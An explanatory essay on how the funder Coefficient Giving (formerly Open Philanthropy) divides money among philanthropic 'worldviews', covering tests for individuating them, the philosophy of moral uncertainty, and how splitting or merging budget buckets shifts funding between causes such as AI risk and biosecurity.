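# How philanthropic worldviews are told apart, and why AI risk shares a catastrophic-risk budget with biosecurity

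## What Coefficient Giving means by a worldview and a bucket

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser in the United States and a major source of money for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It also pays for malaria nets, vaccine research, campaigns against cages for hens and defences against pandemics. It divides its money among several "worldviews", broad sets of beliefs about what matters and how giving does good, and judges each grant by the standards of the worldview behind it rather than ranking all grants on one scale. This practice is called worldview diversification.

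Under such a system, how much money goes to AI risk depends partly on how the funder sorts its beliefs into categories. Suppose a funder gives equal sums to catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare, and splits the first sum evenly between AI and biosecurity (the prevention of pandemics, natural or deliberate). AI then receives a sixth of the total. If the funder instead gives biosecurity its own category, there are four equal sums and AI receives a quarter, even though the total budget and the funder's view of how dangerous AI is have not changed. So whether there is a principled way to tell worldviews apart affects how much money each cause receives.

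Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had given away by 2026 came from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend the grants. Open Philanthropy said in 2018 that staff would supply judgments and reasoning about how to divide money between worldviews, and that the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. Tuna also chairs the board that governs the grantmaking staff, and Moskovitz sits on it (Coefficient Giving, *Our Structure*).

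### Worldviews, causes, buckets and funds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and for some years its chief executive, defined the term in *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016). He used "worldview" for a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that together "favor a certain kind of giving". In his examples, one worldview might imply that charities serving the global poor are the best use of money. Another might favour farm animal welfare, and another the reduction of global catastrophic risks, which are risks of severe and possibly irreversible harm to people worldwide.

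Karnofsky thought the choice between worldviews involved a mix of factual, moral and methodological uncertainty, and that the three were sometimes very hard to disentangle. One factual question is how many hens a campaign gets out of cages per dollar, and one moral question is whether a hen's suffering matters at all compared with a human's. Methodological uncertainty, the least familiar kind, is about how far to trust calculations based on numbers that lack good grounds. For example, someone might put a 10% chance on the claim that chickens matter 10% as much as humans, without good grounds for either figure. Some people would accept whatever conclusion followed from those figures, while others would distrust any conclusion that relied on them.

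A worldview is therefore different from a moral theory. A footnote to *Worldview Diversification* describes people who all accept total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Some also accept the argument of *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay about the enormous number of future lives at stake, and conclude that catastrophic risks come first. Others agree that the far future matters most but think our effects on it are too hard to predict, so they prefer to improve the world in measurable ways now. Their disagreement about prediction and method is enough to give them different worldviews.

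A cause is a single problem that grants address, such as AI risk. A bucket is money that the funder sets aside to spend by the standards of one worldview, or for some other purpose. For example, AI and biosecurity can both draw on a bucket for reducing catastrophic risks. A fund is a working unit with its own grantmakers, such as the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving turned its programme areas into funds when it changed its name, so that other donors could pay into them directly (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

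Coefficient Giving divides its funds differently from its worldviews. It counts 14 funds, but *Worldview Diversification*, its newer statement under the old title, lists only four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. A donor who gives to the AI fund has already decided that the whole gift goes to AI. The boundaries between worldviews matter instead for the Good Ventures money and for donors who ask for advice on spreading a gift across the whole portfolio.

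### One scale or several

In 2018 Open Philanthropy contrasted two ways of dividing its capital. Under the "default approach", the funder chooses a common metric for all grants, such as lives improved per dollar, adjusted for how much each life improves. It estimates how every cause would score and funds whatever scores best. The funder accounts for uncertainty about values by including probabilities in the metric. If a chicken's interests are equally likely to weigh 1% as much as a human's or nothing, each chicken counts as 0.5% of a person. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens then counts as helping 1,500 people and beats a grant that helps 1,000 people. A grant that helps 100,000 chickens counts as helping only 500 people, so it loses.

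Open Philanthropy expected the default approach to put nearly all its money behind a single worldview, whichever one had the largest numbers. Karnofsky's 2016 figures were about $100 for a year of human life saved through malaria nets and about one cent for the equivalent of a year of hen life gained through campaigns against cages, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Even if a hen counts for only 0.5% as much as a human, the campaigns do 50 times as much good per dollar, and a funder who trusted the metric would stop buying nets. Over a longer horizon, there are so many possible future people that reducing catastrophic risks can outweigh everything else, including the hen campaigns.

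Under the "diversifying approach", the funder first divides its money into buckets, then ranks the grants in each bucket by that bucket's own standard. A grant to reduce AI risk has to beat the last grant the funder would otherwise make from the same bucket, but it does not have to beat a grant for malaria nets, which would come from a different bucket.

Coefficient Giving still uses the common metric within buckets, at least where staff can measure results. It converts the outcomes of its global health grants into comparable units and allocates money accordingly. For goals like reducing the probability of a bioterror catastrophe, staff rely more on qualitative comparison. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a "marginalist" habit of moving money towards the higher return until an extra dollar does about as much good in one place as in another. Staff apply this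 within causes and sometimes across them, but some zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews remain. The bucket a grant belongs to therefore determines which other grants it competes with.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy had in mind three buckets that matched its main worldviews and others that had practical purposes. The worldviews came from two questions: whether to judge grants by civilisation's long-run prospects or by the good they do within roughly 50 years, and whether animals count. The answers can be combined in four ways, but Karnofsky treated the two long-termist combinations as practically the same.

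| Bucket in 2018 | What its grants should achieve | Expected size |
|---|---|---|
| Long-termist | Better odds of a good long-run future for civilisation | At least half of all capital, possibly over several buckets |
| Near-termist, human-centric | The most good for people within about 50 years, with animals in effect at zero | Undecided |
| Near-termist, animal-inclusive | The most good over the same period, with most relevant animals at 1% of a human or more | Significant, no figure |
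| Scientific research | A strong and varied research programme | At least $50 million a year |
| Policy | A strong and varied policy programme | At least $50 million a year |
| "Straightforward charity" | Help for people, on plain reasoning without exotic claims | About 10% of all capital |

Science and policy had their own money because expertise in them would be useful under any of the worldviews, and because a funder has to be large enough to attract good advisers and staff. The case for straightforward charity was more personal, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no fully satisfying explanation for it. He suggested that costly giving plainly meant to help the less fortunate is a credible sign of good values. Other board members worried that without it they might deceive themselves about their more speculative projects. Karnofsky thought that less than 1% was clearly too little and more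 than half was clearly too much. In practice the money would go to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for well-evidenced programmes in poor countries.

The 10% allocation held for a while. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over a tenth of the coming year's giving. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, thought the grants added "a modicum of worldview diversification" beyond their measured returns, while his co-author thought the measured returns already captured their full value. Then, in July, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off increase that took the share far above a tenth. Coefficient Giving was speeding up its giving mainly because it expected more money in future. It chose GiveWell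 chiefly to bring the marginal return there closer to that of its other global health grants, which is the default approach applied within one part of the portfolio.

### Why spread the money at all

Karnofsky's case for diversifying rests on two conditions. The first is strong uncertainty. He thought that several worldviews might each turn out to be the best guide to giving if he reasoned better about the evidence he already had, and he tended to see them as being "in the same ballpark of expected value", the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Admitting that one's favourite worldview may be wrong is not enough to meet this condition. Some people would put the far future first even if there were a 99% chance that the arguments for it were misguided, because the payoff would be so vast if they were sound.

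The second condition is diminishing returns. A funder takes the best grants first, so each further dollar in the same cause tends to do less good than the one before. For causes like farm animal welfare and AI risk, Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year would cover the best opportunities and help the field grow. Beyond that, ten times the money might do only twice the good. Returns on cash transfers to the global poor hardly diminish, because there are always more poor households. The level of funding at which returns drop can change a lot in ten years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 and was still looking for more projects to back.

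Karnofsky illustrated the argument with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a fixed sum does one unit of good under each of the nine ordinary worldviews, it does five under the best. A funder with ten such sums can put one into each worldview and get 5 + 9 = 14 units. If it puts all ten into the best worldview, ten times the money does only twice the good there, or 2 × 5 = 10 units. Spreading the money therefore does 1.4 times as much good.

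The result holds only if the best worldview isn't too far ahead. If it is *b* times as good as each of the others, spreading yields *b* + 9 and concentrating yields 2*b*, so the funder should concentrate when *b* is above nine. Karnofsky accepted that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. The example also doesn't favour an even split. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good at any scale, the best division gives the leading worldview 10/19 of the budget and each of the others 1/19, yielding about 15.7 units. Karnofsky defined worldview diversification as putting significant resources behind each of several worldviews, which doesn't require an even split.

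Errors in the estimates strengthen the case for spreading money across worldviews. In a second version of the example, in the footnotes to *Worldview Diversification*, one unknown worldview among the ten is actually worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. A funder who spreads the money is certain to put some into the valuable one and gets at least 1,008 units, while a funder who concentrates it has a one-in-ten chance of having picked that worldview and expects about 208.

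All of this adds up good done under different worldviews in a single unit, and Karnofsky doubted how much sense that made when the worldviews disagree about what is good. His other main argument avoids the problem by imagining people with different values who must agree on how to use money before any of them knows who will have it, a condition philosophers call a veil of ignorance. They would plausibly agree that whoever ends up rich should fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. This is because, on Karnofsky's figures, the rich party would give up at most half of what it could achieve, and the others would be far better off.

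The first reason Coefficient Giving now gives is the lack of a common unit, though it concedes that this idea is controversial among philosophers. It says that it generally divides money by how credible each worldview seems overall, and it claims no "precise formula for balancing worldviews". In 2018, Open Philanthropy said that besides credence (the degree of belief one has in a view), an allocation could reflect how much is at stake if a worldview is right and what bargains its adherents might strike with those of other worldviews. It called an equal split a "blunt and unprincipled" starting point.

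All of these methods need a list of worldviews, but the texts contain much less about how to draw one up. The ten worldviews in Karnofsky's example are stipulated, and the sum comes to 14 only if each has its own supply of good grants. The real list has changed. Scientific research was a bucket with a practical purpose in 2018, and scientific and technological progress is now a worldview. Neither Coefficient Giving nor the 2016 definition provides a rule for turning a bucket into a worldview. The belief that AI is the gravest threat to humanity and the belief that engineered pandemics are the gravest threat are both highly debatable, and each favours a certain kind of giving. Read literally, the definition makes them two worldviews, but Coefficient Giving treats them as one.

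## Tests for counting two views as one worldview

A funder that divides its money among worldviews has to decide which disagreements separate two worldviews and which can remain within one. Philosophers call this individuation. A donor who cares about hens and a donor who thinks animals don't matter at all hold different worldviews by Open Philanthropy's standards. But few people would think that two donors who both care about farmed animals need separate budgets because they disagree about how much a fish matters compared with a hen.

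Open Philanthropy drew its boundaries in 2018 without stating a general rule. Its reasoning and the philosophical literature on moral uncertainty suggest five possible tests, each of them a condition for treating two views as one worldview:

- Moral premises. The people who hold the two views agree about whose interests count, how much they count and what makes one outcome better than another.
- Recommendations. They would make the same grants if they had the same money and the same information.
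- Metric. They would accept a single way of scoring grants, and any disagreement left over would be about which numbers to put into it.
- Speculation. They place the same trust in arguments that go beyond the evidence, and they accept the same gambles.
- Camps. They are mostly the same people, because hardly anyone who has thought about the matter accepts one view and rejects the other.

### A hard case for each test

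The moral-premises test works only if people can tell which of their disagreements are moral, and often they can't. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person in the morally relevant sense, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. Nor does she know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a question of fact, or about which capacities make a creature a person, which is a moral question. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find it implausible that the source of her doubt should affect her decision. Under the moral-premises test, that source would determine whether she was uncertain within one worldview or between two.

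Applied strictly, the test would also produce many more worldviews than Open Philanthropy had. In 2018, a view counted as animal-inclusive if it gave animals at least 1% of a human's moral weight, so people whose figures differed a hundredfold could share a worldview. Long-termism was defined just as loosely. It required giving the creation of a new person with a good life at least 1% of the weight of raising an existing person from low wellbeing to high. It also required some comfort with guesses about how philanthropy affects the distant future. Karnofsky allowed that people could become long-termists without accepting the premise about creating new people, for instance by devoting all their effort to preventing a vast future filled with suffering.

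The recommendations test can be applied without knowing why people disagree, but it is hard to apply when two views agree for different reasons. Suppose one donor favours global health because she gives people alive today extra moral weight, and another because he dislikes risk. They make identical grants. Each is then offered a bet in which they give part of their budget to AI safety now and receive a larger sum later if AI advances slowly. The first donor may accept while the second refuses. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied bargaining between worldviews, noted that two worldviews can both favour global health and still differ in the bets they would take.

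Views with little in common can also agree on a particular grant. Open Philanthropy thought benefits to people alive now might be enough to justify some work on catastrophic risks, in which case a near-termist and a long-termist could both fund it. The recommendations test therefore needs to specify how many grants the two views must agree on, and in what range of circumstances.

The metric test is hard to pass, even for theories that seem closely related. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing and average utilitarianism by the mean. In a population of eight billion, a policy that gives everyone one extra unit of wellbeing scores eight billion on the total view and one on the average view. If a unit counts the same on both scales, the average view has almost no influence on the decision, and any other conversion rate looks arbitrary. *Second Thoughts About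 My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) compares the problem to exchange rates between national currencies. Traders can convert pounds to dollars without a world currency, but they need an exchange rate, and moral theories typically don't provide one.

Long-termism provides a more practical hard case. Suppose that if civilisation survives, there is a 90% chance that its future is good and a 10% chance that it is full of suffering. One grant would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which raises the chance of a good future by 0.9 points and the chance of a terrible one by 0.1. Another grant has no effect on extinction but shifts half a point of probability from the terrible future to the good one. A donor who scores grants by the chance of a good future would prefer the extinction grant, by 0.9 points to 0.5. A donor who only wants to avoid the terrible future would think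 the extinction grant does harm. The two donors could agree to score grants by "favourable long-term outcomes" only if they left "favourable" undefined.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained the split between long-termists and near-termists mainly by their tolerance for speculation. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 podcast interview, she described the long-termist staff as trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers they could be, and the near-termist staff as trying to be the best utilitarian economists. She pointed out that near-termist colleagues did care about future generations. They had funded Target Malaria, an ambitious attempt to eradicate malaria, partly because it would spare people not yet born. But they were uncomfortable with the argument that a bigger future is a better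 one, so reducing the risk of extinction outweighs every other goal. Cotra compared this argument to a train to "crazy town" and said near-termists get off before the stop where only existential risk matters.

Animal welfare is the hard case for the speculation test. Cotra thought the argument for putting animals first closely resembled the long-termist one, since in both a huge population dominates the calculation even if each member gets little weight. Open Philanthropy thought that some people gave animals no weight because they distrusted explicit estimates made in near-total ignorance. If only tolerance for such estimates mattered, animal welfare and long-termism would tend to fall into one worldview and global health into another.

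Rethink Priorities used the usual three categories of global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, but similarly noted that people could be divided in other ways. They might differ mainly in their attitudes to risk, with the cautious preferring global health and the less cautious preferring animal welfare and catastrophic risks. They might instead differ in their standards of evidence, with those who want experiments and quick feedback favouring global health and those comfortable with speculation favouring catastrophic risks. These two divisions don't always match, because a donor may trust a rough estimate and still prefer a safe bet. A third option, which Rethink Priorities adopted in its Moral Parliament software, is to sort worldviews by moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantianism.

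The camps test is the easiest to apply but the least principled, because its result depends on whose opinions the funder looks at. Probably the largest camp believes that charity starts at home, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy didn't let that view "in the door". She said a view first has to be impartial enough, and sensitive enough to the scale of problems, to be admitted. The funder considers how much money it should get only after that. A funder that wants to be impartial therefore needs some reason to admit a view besides the number of people who hold it.

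Camps can also change without anyone discovering a new moral premise, as when a group of people started to talk and write about progress as a cause of its own. Cotra discussed people who look back over the past few centuries, see that science and economic growth made life better, and want more of both without needing a moral theory to explain why. In 2021 she had a lot of sympathy for growth as a possible extra worldview.

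### From four worldviews to three

The 2018 scheme was based on two questions, one about animals and one about the long term. Combining the answers gives four worldviews, two of which Karnofsky merged. Each answer covered a range of views. For example, Open Philanthropy described one version of near-termism with a horizon of about 50 years, and another that counted future generations but capped their importance at 10 to 100 times that of everyone alive today.

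| | Long-termist | Near-termist |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-inclusive | Merged with the view below | Separate worldview, mostly funding farm animal welfare |
| Human-centric | Merged with the view above | Separate worldview, funding work that helps people soon |

Karnofsky used different tests at different points. The two questions mix moral premises with tolerance for speculation. A person could be human-centric because they believe in special obligations to other humans, which is a moral premise, or because they distrust explicit moral weights, which is a view about method. Long-termism required both a moral premise about creating new people and a willingness to act on guesses about the distant future.

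He merged the two long-termist views for other reasons. He thought their practical implications overlapped enough to treat them as almost the same (the recommendations test). He also thought both could share one metric, a grant's effect on the odds that civilisation eventually becomes "highly enlightened, empowered, and robust". On this account, whether a long-termist cares about animals makes little difference, because either way the priority is to get civilisation safely to a point where it can make good decisions.

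The merger is convenient, but it hides a real disagreement. In *Is eventually expanding beyond our solar system necessary*, a listener objected that Cotra's description of the three worldviews seemed to imply that long-termists care only about humans and that people who care about animals must be near-termists. Neither is true by definition. Two long-termists could disagree about whether a civilisation that took factory farming to other planets is enlightened, and then the single metric would work only until they had to choose between making the future safer and making it kinder to animals. Karnofsky's merger is reasonable if such choices are rare among the grants available now.

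Karnofsky defended the two splits with the camps test. He called both crude simplifications of many possible disagreements. People might agree about cows but disagree about chickens, or agree about chickens but disagree about fish. But he believed that in practice most people fell on one side or the other about animals. He thought most also either accepted the basic logic of long-termism or rejected its conclusions wholesale, often for reasons that mixed moral and methodological judgments in unclear ways. He cited no survey, so the claim rests on his experience with people he talked to.

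Open Philanthropy also considered splitting worldviews by style of reasoning, into sequence thinking and cluster thinking. Sequence thinkers follow one chain of argument to its conclusion, however surprising, while cluster thinkers consult many perspectives and limit how far any one of them can move the decision. A third yes-or-no question would have doubled the grid from four cells to eight. Some of those cells would have been nearly empty, since people who distrust long chains of argument seldom become long-termists. Karnofsky's best guess was that the three existing worldviews captured the most serious problems, and he left out the extra split.

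### How philosophers count moral theories

Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask what a person should do if she doesn't know which moral theory is true. The simplest answer, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory she finds most likely. Which theory that is depends on whether she counts similar views as one theory or several.

*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this with a character, Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in a form of utilitarianism that permits the killing and 40% in a theory that forbids it. If she follows her favourite theory, utilitarianism, she should kill. She then learns that what she thought was one theory is two slightly different forms of utilitarianism, and she gives each 30%. Both permit the killing, but the theory that forbids it is now her favourite, at 40%, so she should refrain. Her confidence that killing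 is permissible is still 60%, and the advice has reversed only because she now counts two forms of utilitarianism instead of one.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed a rule for such cases in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), which counts two theories as one if and only if you are sure that they will never recommend different options to you. This strict form of the recommendations test removes the arbitrariness, because Sophie can no longer choose how to count. She must treat the two forms of utilitarianism as separate theories if they might ever recommend different options in a choice she faces.

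MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the rule divides theories so finely that nobody would have much credence in any of them. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one, equally distributed. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. But she doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions and the remaining 2% in utilitarianism. All 98 versions favour the equal distribution in this case, but they disagree in a few rare cases, so under the rule they are separate theories. Utilitarianism is then the theory she has most credence in, so under the rule she should choose the unequal distribution even though she is 98% confident that it is wrong.

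A funder that adopted the rule would be in a worse position than Tracy. It reviews proposals for decades and can hardly be certain that two people with slightly different moral weights will never disagree about a proposal, so almost every set of weights would count as its own worldview.

Relaxing the rule can make it impossible to sort views into separate worldviews. Suppose two views count as one worldview if they agree on at least 90 of every 100 grants. If Anna and Ben disagree on 10 of 100 grants, and Ben and Carla disagree on 10 others, Ben shares a worldview with each of them. But Anna and Carla disagree on 20 grants, so they don't share one with each other, and no grouping of the three fits all of these results. The strict rule avoids this problem, because if Anna never disagrees with Ben and Ben never disagrees with Carla, Anna never disagrees with Carla. However, the strict rule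 produces tiny groups, while the relaxed rule produces groups of a useful size without clear boundaries.

Gustafsson defends the strict rule against the prioritarianism example. He thinks the objection depends on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. This approach, called My Favourite Option, can lead people into a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. If they do, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and a defender of My Favourite Theory can use it. This second reply is fair, but it doesn't supply the grouping, so a funder who feels that fish advocates and hen advocates belong together still has to explain what unites them.

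My Favourite Option has a clear advantage in that its verdicts don't depend on how theories are counted. Sophie is 60% confident that killing is permissible however she divides up utilitarianism. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that it ignores how much is at stake. They describe Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is extremely wrong if it does, another is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third looks like the sensible hedge, but My Favourite Option rules it out because it has no chance of being fully permissible. They prefer to weight the stakes under each theory by the credence in it, at least when the theories are comparable. Splitting a theory into versions that assign the same values doesn't change that sum either, but the sum requires a common scale. This method is the moral counterpart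 of Open Philanthropy's default approach, and the funder needs a list of worldviews only when it gives up on the common scale.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed what amounts to the metric test, which is to group together all the theories whose values can be compared. A person weighs the stakes within each group and then follows the group in which she has the most credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that if none of the theories considered by Tracy, the person in their example, can be compared, she would still follow utilitarianism with only 2% credence in it. This objection matters less for a funder, because people who disagree only about the size of a moral weight can usually compare their scores.

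Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory because of a problem that no counting rule would fix. In his example, you find two theories equally likely and expect news that will raise the probability of one of them to 60%. Following whichever theory is then more likely has an expected value of 3.4 according to each theory, while doing the opposite has an expected value of 4. So you can know in advance that your policy is worse whichever theory is true. He argues that the problem extends to several other methods that avoid comparing theories.

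Doing without theories does not seem to avoid the problem either. Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that people should spread their credence over moral hypotheses too limited to count as theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that comparisons of value still need to be justified, because that need never depended on comparing theories as such. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues that even very minimal definitions of a moral theory leave the expected moral value of an option undefined, and that any rule for acting under moral uncertainty must sometimes give pathological results.

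### Three pairs of views

The five tests give different results when applied to actual disagreements between donors. The table compares donors who disagree about which of two causes to put first.

| Test | Chickens and fish | Preventing extinction and preventing a future full of suffering | Malaria nets and economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral premises | One worldview, if they disagree only about what fish feel | Two | One, if both value human welfare in the same way |
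| Recommendations | Two, at least on small budgets | Two | Two |
| Metric | One | Two | One, if they agree how to compare income with years of life |
| Speculation | One | Roughly one | Two |
| Camps | One | One, on the 2018 division | Two |

In the case of chickens and fish, both donors estimate how many animals a grant would reach and how much each animal can suffer, but they put different numbers into the same calculation. If each has a million dollars, the recommendations test counts them as having different worldviews, because one will spend it on hens and the other on fish. With a billion dollars each, they might both fund all the best projects for both species, and the test would count them as sharing one worldview. The result would then depend on how much money they have, which is odd for a test of what they believe.

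The donors concerned with extinction and with suffering both accept long chains of argument about the distant future, so they are similarly willing to speculate. Karnofsky thought that improving the quality of the long-run future was a much narrower target than preventing extinction, and that aiming at it probably took even more willingness to speculate. The 2018 scheme classed both donors as long-termists, but one may think a grant is harmful when the other thinks it is the best use of money, as in the two hypothetical grants. This conflict is much deeper than the one about fish, and a funder that relied on camps or style of reasoning would miss it.

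The conflict between malaria nets and growth is mostly about evidence. A donor can count the nets and estimate the deaths they prevent. Cotra reported a historical argument for growth, which is that it has done far more for human welfare than redistribution over the past few hundred years. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it wasn't clear whether growth belonged with the long-termists or the near-termists. Coefficient Giving also hasn't settled how to compare the benefits, and the current *Worldview Diversification* lists how to weigh income against life span among the questions that lack a widely accepted answer. It describes four worldviews that differ in their moral priorities, theories of change, kinds of evidence and timescales. Nets and growth differ on at least the last three, but so do many pairs of grants within global health, and Coefficient Giving doesn't say how large a difference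 must be to create a new worldview.

### Whether one test has priority

The metric test has the best claim to come first because it matches the reason for separating worldviews. A funder divides its money into buckets when it doesn't trust a single scale to rank every grant. If both sides of a disagreement accept a scale, the funder can use it and no longer has that reason to separate them. Open Philanthropy's choices fit this idea. Karnofsky was willing to recognise other worldview splits if they caused similar problems for a common metric, and he kept the ones where the problems seemed worst.

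One problem was the lack of a principled exchange rate between different values, and another was circularity. Suppose a near-termist objects to basing decisions on speculative estimates of the far future. If the funder assigns that objection a probability and calculates the expected value of each grant, those estimates will dominate the result. The funder has then used the disputed method to settle the dispute. This explains why a difference in tolerance for speculation can create two worldviews even when moral premises are the same, while a disagreement about the size of a number doesn't.

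Donors' behaviour also gives a rough sign of whether two views share a metric. Cotra argued that declining returns explain why a funder has several causes within a worldview much better than they explain why it has several worldviews. As the best grants in one cause run out, a donor moves to the next cause on the same scale, which was her explanation for funding both AI and biosecurity. A committed long-termist never moves on to malaria nets this way. If the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, even a small chance of improving it is worth more than a certain benefit today, and so is saving the money until a better chance appears. The sign is less clear for animals. Cotra could imagine animal-inclusive donors doing so much for animals that their next dollar would go to people, but human-centric donors would never make the reverse move because they give animals no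 weight.

Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, takes nearly the same position. He recommends that people who are torn between worldviews imagine a set of subagents, each with some of the resources and a different philosophical outlook. When a reader asked how many to have, given that nobody can give every cause proper attention, Chappell replied that he would create a new one where he felt an in-principle tension between different kinds of values. Many causes could compete within each subagent's bucket, and he wouldn't add a fourth bucket to his own three unless "a deeper principle" was at stake, such as the possibility that reducing human suffering and reducing animal suffering are meaningfully different aims. His rule resembles the moral-premises test, but he evidently allows principles about risk as well, since one of his three buckets is for high-impact long shots.

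Chappell's standard leaves a lot to judgment, and so does the metric test, because someone can always refuse a common scale. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, imagined a worldview on which helping one person is fantastically good, so its supporters would meet their own standards almost at once. They might reject every other way of scoring grants, but that wouldn't entitle them to a share of the budget. A funder has to find a view credible before asking whether the view needs its own bucket, and none of the five tests measures credibility.

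The recommendations test is still useful after the metric test has separated two views. If supporters of both views would choose the same grants for the foreseeable future, there is little reason to hire different staff or set different standards for each view. This argument was the stronger part of Karnofsky's case for merging the two long-termist views. Giving each view its own bucket might have left the list of grants unchanged, but it could have changed how much money those grants received in total.

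## When splitting or merging buckets changes who gets the money

Karnofsky's decision in 2018 to treat two long-termist worldviews as one could have reduced the money for long-termist grants, depending on how Open Philanthropy divided its budget. If all four worldviews on its grid had received equal sums, the two long-termist ones would have received half the budget between them, but only a third once merged. If each worldview had instead received money in proportion to the funder's credence in it, merging the two would not have changed their total.

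Suppose a funder with $100 million has 40% credence in worldview A and 30% each in B and C. The funder then decides that A is really two worldviews, A1 and A2, and has 20% credence in each.

| Rule | A's money before the split | Money for A1 and A2 together after it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sums | $33 million | $50 million |
| Sums in proportion to credence | $40 million | $40 million |
| $10 million each, and the rest by credence | $38 million | $44 million |
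| Everything to the likeliest worldview | $100 million | Nothing |
| One pool, with the best grants funded first | Depends on the grants | Same as before |

### Equal sums

If a funder divides a budget equally among *n* buckets, each gets 1/*n* of the money. Splitting one bucket in two raises its combined share to 2/(*n* + 1), which is an increase from 33% to 50% if there were three buckets, or from 10% to about 18% if there were ten. Splitting it into *k* parts raises its combined share to *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1). If one of three buckets is split into ten parts, those parts together get 83% of the budget, and the other two buckets get about 8% each.

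Open Philanthropy considered an even split as a simple way to divide money between two worldviews with no common scale. Halving a sum seems fair when two people with incompatible goals have to share it, and each half would cover the best opportunities on its side. But Karnofsky suspected that the approach was intuitively appealing for misleading reasons. Worldviews can't be counted the way people can, so "one share each" has no fixed meaning.

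Partition dependence is psychologists' term for the tendency of an allocation to change when the same options are grouped differently. A funder can show this tendency without adopting equal division as a rule. Suppose a committee starts from an even split and moves only halfway towards the shares implied by its credences. It gives A about $37 million when A is one of three worldviews, but gives A1 and A2 $45 million together when A is split into them, making four.

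The funder could limit the effect by dividing the money one question at a time. For example, it could give half to long-termists and half to near-termists, then divide the near-termist half between those who count animals and those who don't. Long-termists would keep their half however many groups the near-termists were divided into. But each worldview's share would then depend on the order of the questions. With three worldviews, A, B and C, if the funder first separates A from the other two, A gets half the money and B and C get a quarter each. If it first separates C, then C gets half and A gets a quarter.

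### Sums in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call division by credence "Proportionality", meaning that a person with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. In their example, Jane is torn between a deworming programme abroad and soup kitchens near her home. They think many people share their intuition that she should split her fortune between the two. They add that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported the practice.

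Under this rule, splitting A into A1 and A2 has no effect if A1 and A2 cannot both be true and together cover every way A could be true. The credence in A is then the sum of the credences in A1 and A2. Similarly, the chance of rain on a given day is the chance that the first rain falls in the morning plus the chance that it falls later.

The credences no longer add up like this if a person can accept both parts. Suppose A is the view that preventing catastrophes comes first, and the funder splits it into the view that preventing catastrophe X is a top priority and the view that preventing catastrophe Y is. Someone who accepts A may well accept both, so the funder could have 40% credence in each. The four credences then add up to 140%. If the funder scales them down to total 100%, the two parts of A get 57% of the money, although the funder is no more confident in A than before.

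Splitting can also matter because of how a group combines its members' opinions. Open Philanthropy considered asking staff to enter their credences in a spreadsheet and then calculating the median allocation to each worldview. Suppose three staff members have credences of 30%, 20% and 30% in A and put the rest on B, so the medians are 30% and 70%. They then split A into A1 and A2. One of the two with 30% puts it all on A1, the other puts it all on A2, and the third puts 10% on each. The median for each part is now 10%. With B still at 70%, the medians add up to 90%, and after rescaling, the two parts of A together get 22% of the money instead of 30%. Using averages avoids the problem, because the average credence in A is about 27% whether or not it is split.

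Open Philanthropy expected to compromise between dividing money among worldviews by credence and dividing it by credence multiplied by stakes. It imagined having 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another whose best opportunities, if that worldview is correct, are 1,000 times as good. Multiplying credence by stakes would give the second worldview 99.6% of the money. Under either method, splitting a worldview into rival parts with the same stakes doesn't change their combined share, because each part keeps the full stakes and takes only some of the credence.

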